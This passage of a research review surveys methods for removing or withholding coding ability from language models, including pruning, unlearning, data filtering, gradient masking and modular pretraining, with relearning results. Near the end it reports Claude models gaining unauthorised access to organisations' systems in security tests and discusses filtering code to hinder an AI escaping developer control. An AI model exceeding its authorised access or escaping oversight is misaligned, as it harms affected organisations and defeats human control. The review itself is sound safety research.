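Pochinkov and Schoots mostly pruned the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. At each step they deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons by setting their weights to zero, then recalculated the scores in case other neurons had taken over the deleted neurons' function. After 50 steps, no feed-forward neurons were left. The method takes so little compute that all the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

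### What the cut cost

One of the models Pochinkov and Schoots pruned was OPT-6.7B, which Meta released in 2022. They measured how often its top prediction for the next token was correct. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. By the time accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. These drops are relative to the model's accuracy before pruning. For example, a smaller OPT model started with 70% accuracy on code and 51% on general text, so relative drops of 80% and 20% would leave it at about 14% and 41%.

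They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. By the time pruning had doubled perplexity on general text, it had raised perplexity on code 64-fold. Loss had therefore risen by 0.7 on general text and 4.2 on code. Even an increase of 0.7 is serious, since the unpruned 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model had a loss of only 2.5 on general text.

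Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, as expected, since programming languages share many constructions. Results also differed between model families. The table shows the largest gap, in points, between accuracy lost on code and on general text at any stage of pruning.

| Neurons deleted | OPT, 1.3B | Galactica, 1.3B | Pythia, 1.4B | RoBERTa, 355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
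| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Pythia, whose feed-forward neurons separated least well, was the only one of these models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to remove. They now suspect that it makes neurons more specialised, but the model families also differ in their training data and internal design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

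### What next-token accuracy leaves out

These results are good evidence that some neurons matter far more for code than for general text. Ignoring the 50 most common tokens made the separation slightly clearer, so easy tokens such as line breaks don't explain it. The results are weaker evidence that a developer could remove coding from a capable model, because OPT and the others were poor models even for their time and nobody tested whether the pruned versions could write a program. A working program needs dozens of correct tokens in a row, so the 35% loss might already be enough to stop a model from programming, with modest damage elsewhere.

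The retain set still contained some code, because Pochinkov and Schoots removed only the text labelled as coming from GitHub. Part of the measured damage to general text was therefore probably damage to code. They expect a cleaner retain set would slightly improve their results.

More seriously, the researchers tested neither mathematics nor planning after removing coding ability. Accuracy on general text depends mostly on ordinary prose, so a model could lose much of its arithmetic ability without a visible change in that score, and later experiments suggest that this happens.

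### Neurons that serve both code and arithmetic

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, applied selective pruning to four Gemma and Llama models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They could remove mathematics and keep coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of neurons deleted. They suggest that the two skills share neurons.

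Sharing alone doesn't explain why only one direction failed. When Pochinkov and Schoots had earlier pruned Llama 2 to stop it from producing toxic text, its score on a broad knowledge test dropped to zero after two small rounds of pruning. They suspected that the method had deleted a few neurons with very large activations, on which the whole network depended. Deleting such neurons could also have caused the nonsense in the later experiment.

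In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) protected the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, then looked for neurons that responded mainly to English, Spanish, Chinese or code. The table shows how many school word problems from GSM8K three models solved with different groups of neurons switched off. Each group made up 2% of the total.

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5, 1.5B (%) | Llama 3.2, 3B (%) | Mistral, 7B (%) |
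|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |

Switching off the code neurons lowered the arithmetic score by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random ones. The test had only 150 questions, but each gap is more than three standard errors. Switching off the neurons for one kind of text barely changed the average loss on the other three, compared with switching off random neurons. A model can therefore predict ordinary text about as well as before and still lose half or more of its arithmetic ability, which the 2024 measurements would not have detected.

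However, these neurons may not be specific to code. The comparison included no mathematical text, so a neuron that handles digits and equals signs would look like a code neuron. The code also came from MBPP, where more than half of the tasks that Austin and colleagues examined were mathematical. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* provides direct evidence that code and arithmetic share neurons. It copied the activations of shared arithmetic neurons from a problem the model had solved in one format, such as Python, to the same problem in a format where it had failed. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. A method that deletes whatever is active on code will probably delete these shared neurons too, unless the retain set includes mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues could test whether their neurons are specific to code by adding mathematical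 text as a fifth category and counting how many code neurons remained.

### Single languages and whole experts

It may be easier to remove one programming language than all of them. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, ranked neurons by activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the model's predictions depend on each neuron. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, switching off 315 neurons cut the success rate for Go from 34.8% to 4.3%, while Python fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Switching off the Python neurons was less selective. It cut Python to 7.9%, but it also cut JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%. In a larger Qwen coding model, switching off the Python neurons hardly changed JavaScript. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that, for some languages, a different method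 of selecting neurons found no set that mainly affected that language.

Yin and colleagues also found a set of neurons that was important for all five languages they tested. It made up less than 0.9% of the neurons in each model, and switching it off reduced every coding score to zero. These neurons may not be specific to programming, since switching off the same number of random neurons lowered each score by between 49% and 77%. The study tested only coding, so the models may have lost the ability to produce anything sensible.

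Mixture-of-experts models can be cut in larger pieces, by removing whole experts. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) aimed to keep coding ability rather than remove it, and deleted the experts that mattered least to a mixture of 70% coding data and 30% general data. With half of its experts removed, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 89.6% of HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, compared with 89.0% before. Its score on a stricter version of MBPP fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Its perplexity rose by 131% on general conversation and by 2% on code.

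Much of the network is therefore useful for conversation but not for short Python exercises. Removing the experts needed for coding might still harm other abilities, such as mathematics. Jha's results also show that perplexity can be a misleading measure of coding ability. The model with a quarter of its experts left had lower perplexity on code than the one with three-eighths left, but scored seven points lower on HumanEval+.

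*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examined how the same Qwen model routes text among its 256 experts. The 128 experts ranked highest on code handled 81.3% of the routing for code, while the 128 ranked highest on Wikipedia text handled 38.0%. The two groups shared 58 experts, slightly fewer than the 64 expected by chance. The model clearly separates code from encyclopedia prose, but the comparison did not include mathematics, so it doesn't show whether code and mathematics use different experts. The routing differences that Zhao and colleagues reported don't show this either.

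### Subtracting coding from the parameters

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the skill they wanted to remove and then subtracted the resulting change from its parameters, rather than deleting neurons. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write 1,009 answers to MBPP problems, used them to train a small add-on, and subtracted four times its effect. They then added the effect of training on mathematics problems and subtracted some more of the effect of training on coding. They chose mathematics as the skill to retain because earlier work had found that mathematics and coding activate overlapping neurons.

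The table compares their method with two alternatives. RMU is an existing method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the forget data, and Ext-Sub is an earlier form of subtraction. MBPP+ is the stricter version of MBPP.

| Method | Llama 3: MBPP+ (%) | Llama 3: GSM8K (%) | Mistral: MBPP+ (%) | Mistral: GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 74.4 | 45.0 | 37.6 |
| RMU | 15.9 | 74.6 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
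| Ext-Sub | 5.0 | 55.3 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.0 | 65.1 | 0.0 | 44.1 |

The Llama model lost 9 points on GSM8K, about five standard errors, although Xie and colleagues conclude that their method leaves unrelated skills unharmed. The loss would have been larger without the extra mathematics training, which used GSM8K's practice problems. The first subtraction cut the score to 59.6%, and the training raised it to 68.2% before the final subtraction. The training probably also explains why Mistral's score ended up higher than it started. A different mathematics test would better measure how much the unlearning harmed mathematical ability.

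RMU's result on Llama is the most encouraging for a developer. It removed 72% of the MBPP+ score with no loss on GSM8K. But the model still solved 16% of problems at the first attempt, and it can solve more with repeated attempts. The methods that nearly eliminated coding in Llama all damaged mathematics. On Mistral, RMU removed only a quarter of the coding score. It is also unclear how general the forgetting was, because the forget data came from MBPP prompts and the tests used the same kind of exercise. The models may partly have lost the ability to respond to that format. Pochinkov and Schoots had already asked whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of programming or its handling of code-like prompts.

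Some methods only block the output. Li and colleagues built a detector that recognises the pattern of activations typical of a coding request and replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid. For most of the skills they tested, it reduced performance on the targeted skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. But the model can still program, and anyone who has its parameters can turn the detector off. *UNBIND* (2026) uses "code unlearning" for a different purpose, to stop a model from reproducing particular pieces of code while preserving its ability to program well.

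### Would coding come back?

Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that deleting neurons is more likely to eliminate a behaviour than to hide it. They could have tested this by training the pruned models on code and counting the steps until coding returned, but they considered retraining too expensive. Nobody seems to have run this test since, and Xie and colleagues didn't test relearning after their subtraction either.

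The most closely related evidence suggests that recovery might be fast. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deleted the neurons that two small models relied on most to recognise names of people, places and organisations. One model's score dropped to 0.034 out of 1, but after two passes through the training data it was within 0.022 of its original level. The concepts had moved to neurons in earlier layers. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that Qwen coding and mathematics models also improved clearly with further training after pruning. Jha reports that light training reversed about half of the loss from aggressive pruning, although that pruning was meant to preserve coding ability.

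A capable model might also learn to program quickly from scratch, so a test should train a pruned model and a similar model that has never been trained on code on the same small amount of code. If the pruned model learned to program much sooner, pruning had left some of the ability in place. Other unlearning methods have held up poorly against further training, so a developer shouldn't rely on pruning until someone has run this test.

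## 2025–2026: keeping a capability out during pretraining

To avoid having to find and remove an ability after training, a developer can filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data, or train on that text but steer what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters and then delete them. In tests on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, further training was less effective at restoring what these methods removed than what unlearning removed, and both methods did little harm to unrelated abilities. However, none of the tests tried to remove programming as a whole. Most removed a body of knowledge, such as medicine or biology, and the only one to target code removed a single programming language.

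### Leaving out whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that excluded text related to biological weapons. They tested the models on questions that experts had written to be related to such weapons but harmless in themselves.

The filter had two stages. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents, and any document with fewer than two of these terms passed. A small classifier could then judge the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The comparison kept the training budget fixed at 550 billion tokens per model, so the filtered models went through the remaining text slightly more than once.

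When the filtered models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The multiple-choice scores are less reliable, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. The filtered models showed no clear decline in everyday physics, understanding of passages or general knowledge outside biology.

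The filtered models also resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods applied after pretraining.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than learning a programming language from a manual, and talkie learned very little Python from the examples in its prompt. A more capable model trained without code might learn much more from its prompt.

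In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report that a similar filter on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered the score on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing and had little knowledge to remove. The filter cut that advantage by a third. It did not significantly worsen predictions of prose and code, or scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The results for mathematics were noisier, with filtering helping at some settings and hurting at others.

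This experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. A large model following written instructions was the best classifier at recognising artificial examples of harmful text. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial examples.

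### Leaving out single tokens

A document often covers more than one subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models trained on educational web pages. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, and 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. Removing whole pages therefore loses a lot of harmless text and still leaves some medical text behind. A developer trying to remove code would have the same problem with code-adjacent text.

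To filter individual tokens, Rathi and Radford first labelled a sample of them using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into components people can interpret. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over all the pretraining text. One version of the filter left medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

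Hiding the tokens worked best. With this method, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The 7,000-fold slowdown may overstate the loss of ability, because the filter directly affects how well the model predicts medical tokens. Exam questions are a fairer test, and the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of them. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

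Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. In separate tests with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering hurt performance in biology less than document filtering that removed the same amount of medical ability.

Filtering became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of training was over to start it. Labelling errors also weakened it quickly. A stricter filter could make up for a poor classifier, but it removed more useful text and made the models less capable in general.

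Rathi and Radford's classifier detects text about medicine, and they point out that it may miss text that makes a model better at medicine but doesn't look medical. This problem is probably larger for programming. Training on mathematics improved coding in several of the reinforcement learning experiments, and training on office work improved software engineering. A filter that detects code would leave all of that material in the training data.

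### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Any filter has to balance missing some of the target against removing useful text. The full filter that O'Brien and colleagues built caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target. That figure comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), in which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of such mistakes.

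Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment the subject was biology, and they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The model then trains on all of the data, but the procedure depends on the label:

| Text | Prediction | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | whole network | only the reserved parameters change |
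| Labelled as something else | reserved parameters switched off | only the other parameters change |
| Unlabelled | whole network | everything changes |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the network has been trained to work without them, so it should still perform well.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model in this way on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which 3.7% were about biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

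The masked model was worse at predicting biology than either filtered model. In neighbouring fields, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It was also slightly worse than an ordinary model at predicting general text, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute. The filtered models had no such penalty, since all their training compute went to the remaining subjects.

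Masking probably did better at removing biology because articles on other subjects also contain some biology. A weak filter leaves this text in, so it trains the whole network. With masking, the reserved parameters specialise in biology, and after that even unlabelled biology mostly changes those parameters rather than the rest of the network.

A second experiment measured this effect by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. After the deletion, a model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% as many. The leakage shrank as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also an unusually easy target because it has its own vocabulary. Code and arithmetic share digits, symbols and operations, so a model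 may not separate them as well.

### Several models from one training run

Some developers may want a model that can help a trusted laboratory with virology but cannot help anyone else with it. With filtering, they need a separate training run for every combination of abilities. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces all the combinations in one run.

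GRAM keeps the feed-forward network in each layer as the core and puts a much smaller one, called a module, beside it for every restricted subject. With x as the input to the layer, the output is

output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(x),

where Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

Each training batch comes either from general data or from one restricted subject. On general data, the core makes the predictions and learns from them. In the larger experiments, one randomly chosen module was also switched on for a fifth of these batches, so that the core would work well with or without a module. On data from a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module make the predictions together. The module always learns from these batches, while the core and the other shared parameters learn from them only half the time. To withhold a subject from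 a user, the developer switches off its module.

### Compute ratio

Losses on different subjects are hard to compare, because some subjects are easier to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio,

CR = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_base).

L(s) is the loss that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, has on a subject after s training steps. L⁻¹ gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. ℓ is the final loss of the model under test, and ℓ_base is that of the ordinary model. L(s) is a smooth curve of the form A(s + s₀)^−α, fitted to about 100 measurements taken during training.

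Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology falls in proportion to s^−0.1, where s is the number of training steps, and reaches 2.0 after 10,000 steps. A second model, with its virology module switched off, has a loss of 2.2. The ordinary model reached that loss at step 10,000 × (2.0/2.2)¹⁰, or about 3,855, so the compute ratio is 0.39. A 10% higher loss is therefore equivalent to losing 61% of the training compute. The ratio should be close to 1 for abilities the developer wants to keep and low for the others. It doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer, so a ratio of 0.39 doesn't mean the model knows 39% as much virology.

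A model can have a fairly high ratio on a subject it has never seen, because general language ability helps it predict any text. Roland and colleagues trained 26-million-parameter models on two million machine-written children's stories and treated four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters, as restricted. The last column of the table gives the ratio after brief further training on the removed topics.

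| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM needed one training run instead of five and nearly matched filtering. Filtering left a ratio of 0.78, since a story about aliens mostly uses the same words as any other story. When a story opened with a strange whirring sound outside, both the GRAM model and the model trained without alien stories continued it with robots.

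The same stories provide a small measurement of entanglement. When text on restricted topics never changed the shared parameters, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on restricted topics. When it always changed them, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89. The restricted stories evidently taught the model things that were useful elsewhere, and keeping that benefit meant keeping more of its ability on the restricted topics.

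### GRAM on real subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general data totaled 16 billion tokens: 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion of code and 160 million from general scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Roland and colleagues included the general papers so that learning what scientific papers look like would not be mistaken for learning a restricted subject.

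GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. A simpler method also performed about as well. It trains a model on general data alone, then adds a small set of new parameters for each subject. Unlike GRAM, it became worse when several subjects were switched on together.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. With both GRAM and filtering, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, while general ability held up well. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject and can't be learned from other text. If this also applies to code, leaving code out of the training data would reduce a large model's ability to predict code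 more than a small one's.

These trends are less certain for the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters, because each was trained only once. GRAM's score on the subject it kept was also unusually high at 5 billion, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined updates from different batches. In a test at 200 million parameters, that change alone raised an ordinary model's compute ratio on the restricted subjects from 0.76 to 1.00. Small differences in compute ratio between methods therefore don't mean much.

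The ratios also can't be compared directly with the 7,000-fold slowdown for medicine, which would be a compute ratio of about 0.00014. Rathi and Radford compared their models with unfiltered models of different sizes rather than with earlier stages of a single run. Their ordinary model had also seen far more medicine than the ordinary model in the GRAM experiment had seen of virology or Lisp, so filtering removed more. Code is usually a much larger part of the training data than any of GRAM's restricted subjects, so it is more like medicine in this respect.

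Nobody can label a web-sized corpus perfectly. In a separate test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data. Filtering treated all unlabelled text as general data, so the filtered model still learned from half of the restricted text. GRAM switched on the core and every module for unlabelled batches and trained them all. With the modules switched off after training, GRAM's ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better on these subjects). GRAM did slightly worse on general data, at 0.96 against 0.99.

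This could be GRAM's main advantage for code, which is hard to find in ordinary web pages. But the test removed labels from half of every portion of the data, so the modules still had plenty of labelled examples of every kind. A real classifier's mistakes would be more systematic. For example, it might catch nearly all Python files but miss most pseudocode, leaving the module with fewer labelled examples of pseudocode to learn from.

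### One language is not programming

Lisp made up 0.25% of the training data in the 800-million-parameter experiment. The general data included sixty times as much code in other languages, so a model with its Lisp module switched off had still been trained on many loops, functions and variables. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to represent a specialised or private codebase, so it makes sense that they left the other languages in. But the result provides very little evidence about the effects of removing programming as a whole.

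Even the result for Lisp is incomplete. The paper shows Lisp's own compute ratio only in a chart, and its main averages combine Lisp with the three other subjects. The paper measures only loss, so we don't know whether the model could still write a working Lisp program. It might write simple ones using what it learned from similar languages. Yin and colleagues found, by switching off neurons, that some languages separate more cleanly than others.

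The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, so it did not hold programming ability either. Without it, the model knew less of that literature but had still trained on 2.4 billion tokens of code.

To confine all programming to a module, a developer would have to reclassify those 2.4 billion tokens, about 15% of the data, as restricted. GRAM's modules were a tenth as wide as the core and were trained on far smaller datasets, so a programming module would probably have to be larger. The effect on mathematics is harder to predict. Roland and colleagues caution that where unwanted abilities overlap substantially with desired ones, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method". Such overlap is more likely for programming than for virology, given the evidence that code and arithmetic share neurons.

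### How quickly a missing subject comes back

Researchers measure relearning by training a model further on the removed subject and counting the tokens it needs to match a model whose training included that subject throughout. Shilov and colleagues did this for biology and included RMU, the unlearning method that Xie and colleagues had tested on coding.

| How the model lost biology | Biology tokens needed to recover (millions) |
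|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 |
| Weak filter | 85 |
| Strict filter | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The masked and strictly filtered models therefore needed two-thirds as much biology data as the ordinary model had seen. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth, so it must have kept most of its knowledge in a form that was easy to restore.

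Other studies found the same weakness in unlearning. In the experiment with children's stories, a short period of further training restored performance on the unlearned topics to a level equivalent to 98% of the baseline's compute. Rathi and Radford found that, at 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU recovered its medical ability with one-thirteenth as many tokens as a model trained with medical tokens hidden. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal handling of dangerous text. Its effect soon wore off even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking did have the advantage of making models worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

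Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They ranked web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which held 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, changing the parameters to make the most medical of the removed pages less likely. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The last two columns give the increase in loss on correct exam answers relative to an unfiltered model, before any relearning.

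| Method | Medical tokens needed to recover (millions) | Medical questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 | +4.09 | +0.59 |

Relearning took 20 times as much training with DETER as with document filtering alone. In a model with 113 million parameters, it took only 3 times as much, so suppression seems to work better in larger models. RMU reduced medical ability the most at first, but hardly slowed relearning.

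All four methods made the models worse at biology, and DETER did so more than document filtering. For programming, the most closely related subject is probably mathematics. Training a model to assign lower probability to code could easily also make it worse at equations, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Even DETER's resistance was small in absolute terms. The model's ability to predict medical text recovered after training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, about 0.01% of the amount used to pretrain it. On medical exam questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the test. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once.

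A filtered model needed 92 million tokens to recover in Shilov and colleagues' study but 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's, probably largely because the studies used different kinds of text. Shilov and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of encyclopedia articles that they had been trained on. Glarou and Jaggi trained theirs on web pages and tested them on medical papers, which the unfiltered model had not specifically trained on either. A filtered model could therefore recover much of its lost performance just by adapting to the style of those papers. A relearning test for code would need to rule out this effect, for example by checking whether the model's programs work.

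The amount of further training also needs to suit the size of the model. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject for models of every size. That was 22% of the tokens the smallest ordinary model had originally seen on each subject, but only 0.2% for the largest. Larger models appeared to resist relearning better, but at least part of this trend must come from their receiving less further training relative to their original training.

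## What this means for a broadly capable model that cannot program

A developer might want a model that can't program because it would be less dangerous. It would have trouble attacking computer systems and couldn't run AI experiments unaided. In the models researchers have tested, leaving code files out of the training data reduced reasoning ability only slightly. But a filter strict enough to prevent programming would also have to remove text closely related to code, and the resulting model couldn't do much of the other work that models now do by writing programs.

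### What a developer would gain

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. IAPS worries that defenders will fall behind attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate their work and face fewer obstacles.

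Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model so risky that it launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI, a research group, sceptics of the danger replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a reasonable argument against panic, but one launch without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how dangerous later models will be.

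In an online discussion of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which filtered biology out of pretraining data, one commenter suggested doing the same with everything about programming and hacking, to make it harder for an AI system to escape its developers' control. The commenter expected a superintelligence to escape anyway, but thought the filter might leave more time to stop a dangerous but less capable system. The commenter doubted that this would ever become policy, because coding is one of the main commercial reasons for building these systems.

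Withholding coding ability from a model would protect better against the model's own misbehavior than against criminals. Criminals can switch to another developer's model, and IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are only seven months behind American ones. A developer worried about what its own best model might do can withhold the ability without waiting for other developers to do the same. But some attacks need little programming, and a model that can't write software could still try a stolen password or persuade an employee to reveal one.

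### Facts and skills

The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed facts, such as details about pathogens, that a model can't easily work out. Programming is more of a skill, and it takes logic, arithmetic, careful reading and the ability to break a task into steps, all of which a capable model needs for other work.

The idea of a program is also part of mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows a table of rules, and a filter could hardly remove work like this without removing much of mathematical logic. A capable model with a manual and a computer to test its attempts on might learn to program much as a person does, using error messages to find its mistakes. The vintage model talkie learned almost no Python from examples, but it was weak and had neither a manual nor a computer.

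However, programming also depends on many arbitrary facts. Suppose a model that has never seen code has to average one column of a spreadsheet. It can work out that it should open the file, go through the rows, add up the numbers and divide by how many there are, but not that Python gives the length of a list with `len` rather than `size`, which library reads spreadsheets, or that library's name for a column. Professional software involves thousands of such names, and a filter can remove them from the training data just as it removes facts about pathogens.

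A critic of *Deep Ignorance* argued that a model might also infer facts filtered from its training data, using general science and traces in news and fiction, and that current models may just be too weak to do so. If that is right, filtering facts will become less effective as models improve. Facts and skills therefore differ mainly in how much a model can deduce from what it still knows. It can deduce much of programming, and public manuals contain most of the rest. To keep a model from programming, a developer would have to control what it can read while it works as well as what it reads in training.

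A model that knows no programming language could still describe a procedure precisely in English, and a cheaper coding model could translate it into Python. Withholding code from one model therefore does little to stop a person who is willing to use two. It does more to limit a model acting alone, provided the developer doesn't give it access to a coding model.

### What a code filter would have to catch

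Removing only source files would not be enough, because Zhao and colleagues' models still learned some programming from notebooks, tutorials and programming questions. Anyone designing a thorough filter would have to consider at least the following material.

| Material | What it teaches about programming | What removing it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source files in repositories | complete working programs | most programming ability, but little average mathematics in the 2026 experiment |
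| Tutorials, notebooks and question-and-answer pages | how to turn a description into a program | many explanations of statistics, mathematics and science |
| Algorithms in papers and textbooks | loops, conditions and ways of storing data | parts of mathematics, engineering and economics |
| Spreadsheet formulas | functions, conditions and stored values | accounting, finance and other office work |
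| Markup, such as HTML and LaTeX | nesting and commands | the structure of documents and much typeset mathematics |

It is hard to say whether writing spreadsheet formulas counts as programming. The formula `=IF(B2>100, B2*0.9, B2)` gives a 10% discount on orders above 100. It contains a function, a condition and something like a variable, but most people who write such formulas would not call themselves programmers. LaTeX is even harder to classify. Mathematicians use it to typeset equations, but it also lets them define their own commands, which makes it a programming language. A filter could delete the definitions and keep the equations, but it would have to tell them apart in millions of documents.

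Filtering single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, could hide the code in a tutorial and keep the prose around it. But a sentence such as "go through the list and remember the largest number so far" describes a program in ordinary words. A filter that removed all such sentences would also have to remove recipes, tax instructions and the method for long division. A practical filter would probably remove only programming notation, leaving a model that could design an algorithm but couldn't write it in a programming language.

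Code-adjacent text is a particular problem because the same passages may teach both reasoning and programming. A tutorial might ask for the total of all a shop's orders above £50, then show the line `sum(x for x in orders if x > 50)` and the result, 180. To predict the code, a model has to turn a loose description into an exact procedure, and to predict the result, it has to carry that procedure out. Both are good practice for word problems, but turning a description into code is also what HumanEval tests. The developer can't keep that practice without also teaching programming, because the model learns both from predicting the same tokens.

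Hiding the code but keeping the description and the result would preserve some of the practice. Worked mathematics might preserve more, since it involves turning descriptions into equations and solving them. It is unknown whether mathematics can fully replace code-adjacent text, which Zhao and colleagues kept in the training data of all their models.

### What else the model would lose

Many models now write programs to do work unrelated to software. An agent usually calls a tool by writing a short structured message, such as the name of a calendar function with a date and a list of guests. A developer could teach a model that cannot program a fixed set of these messages, or use ordinary software to translate English requests into them. Either approach would cover common tools, though the model would learn a little more syntax with each new message format it was taught.

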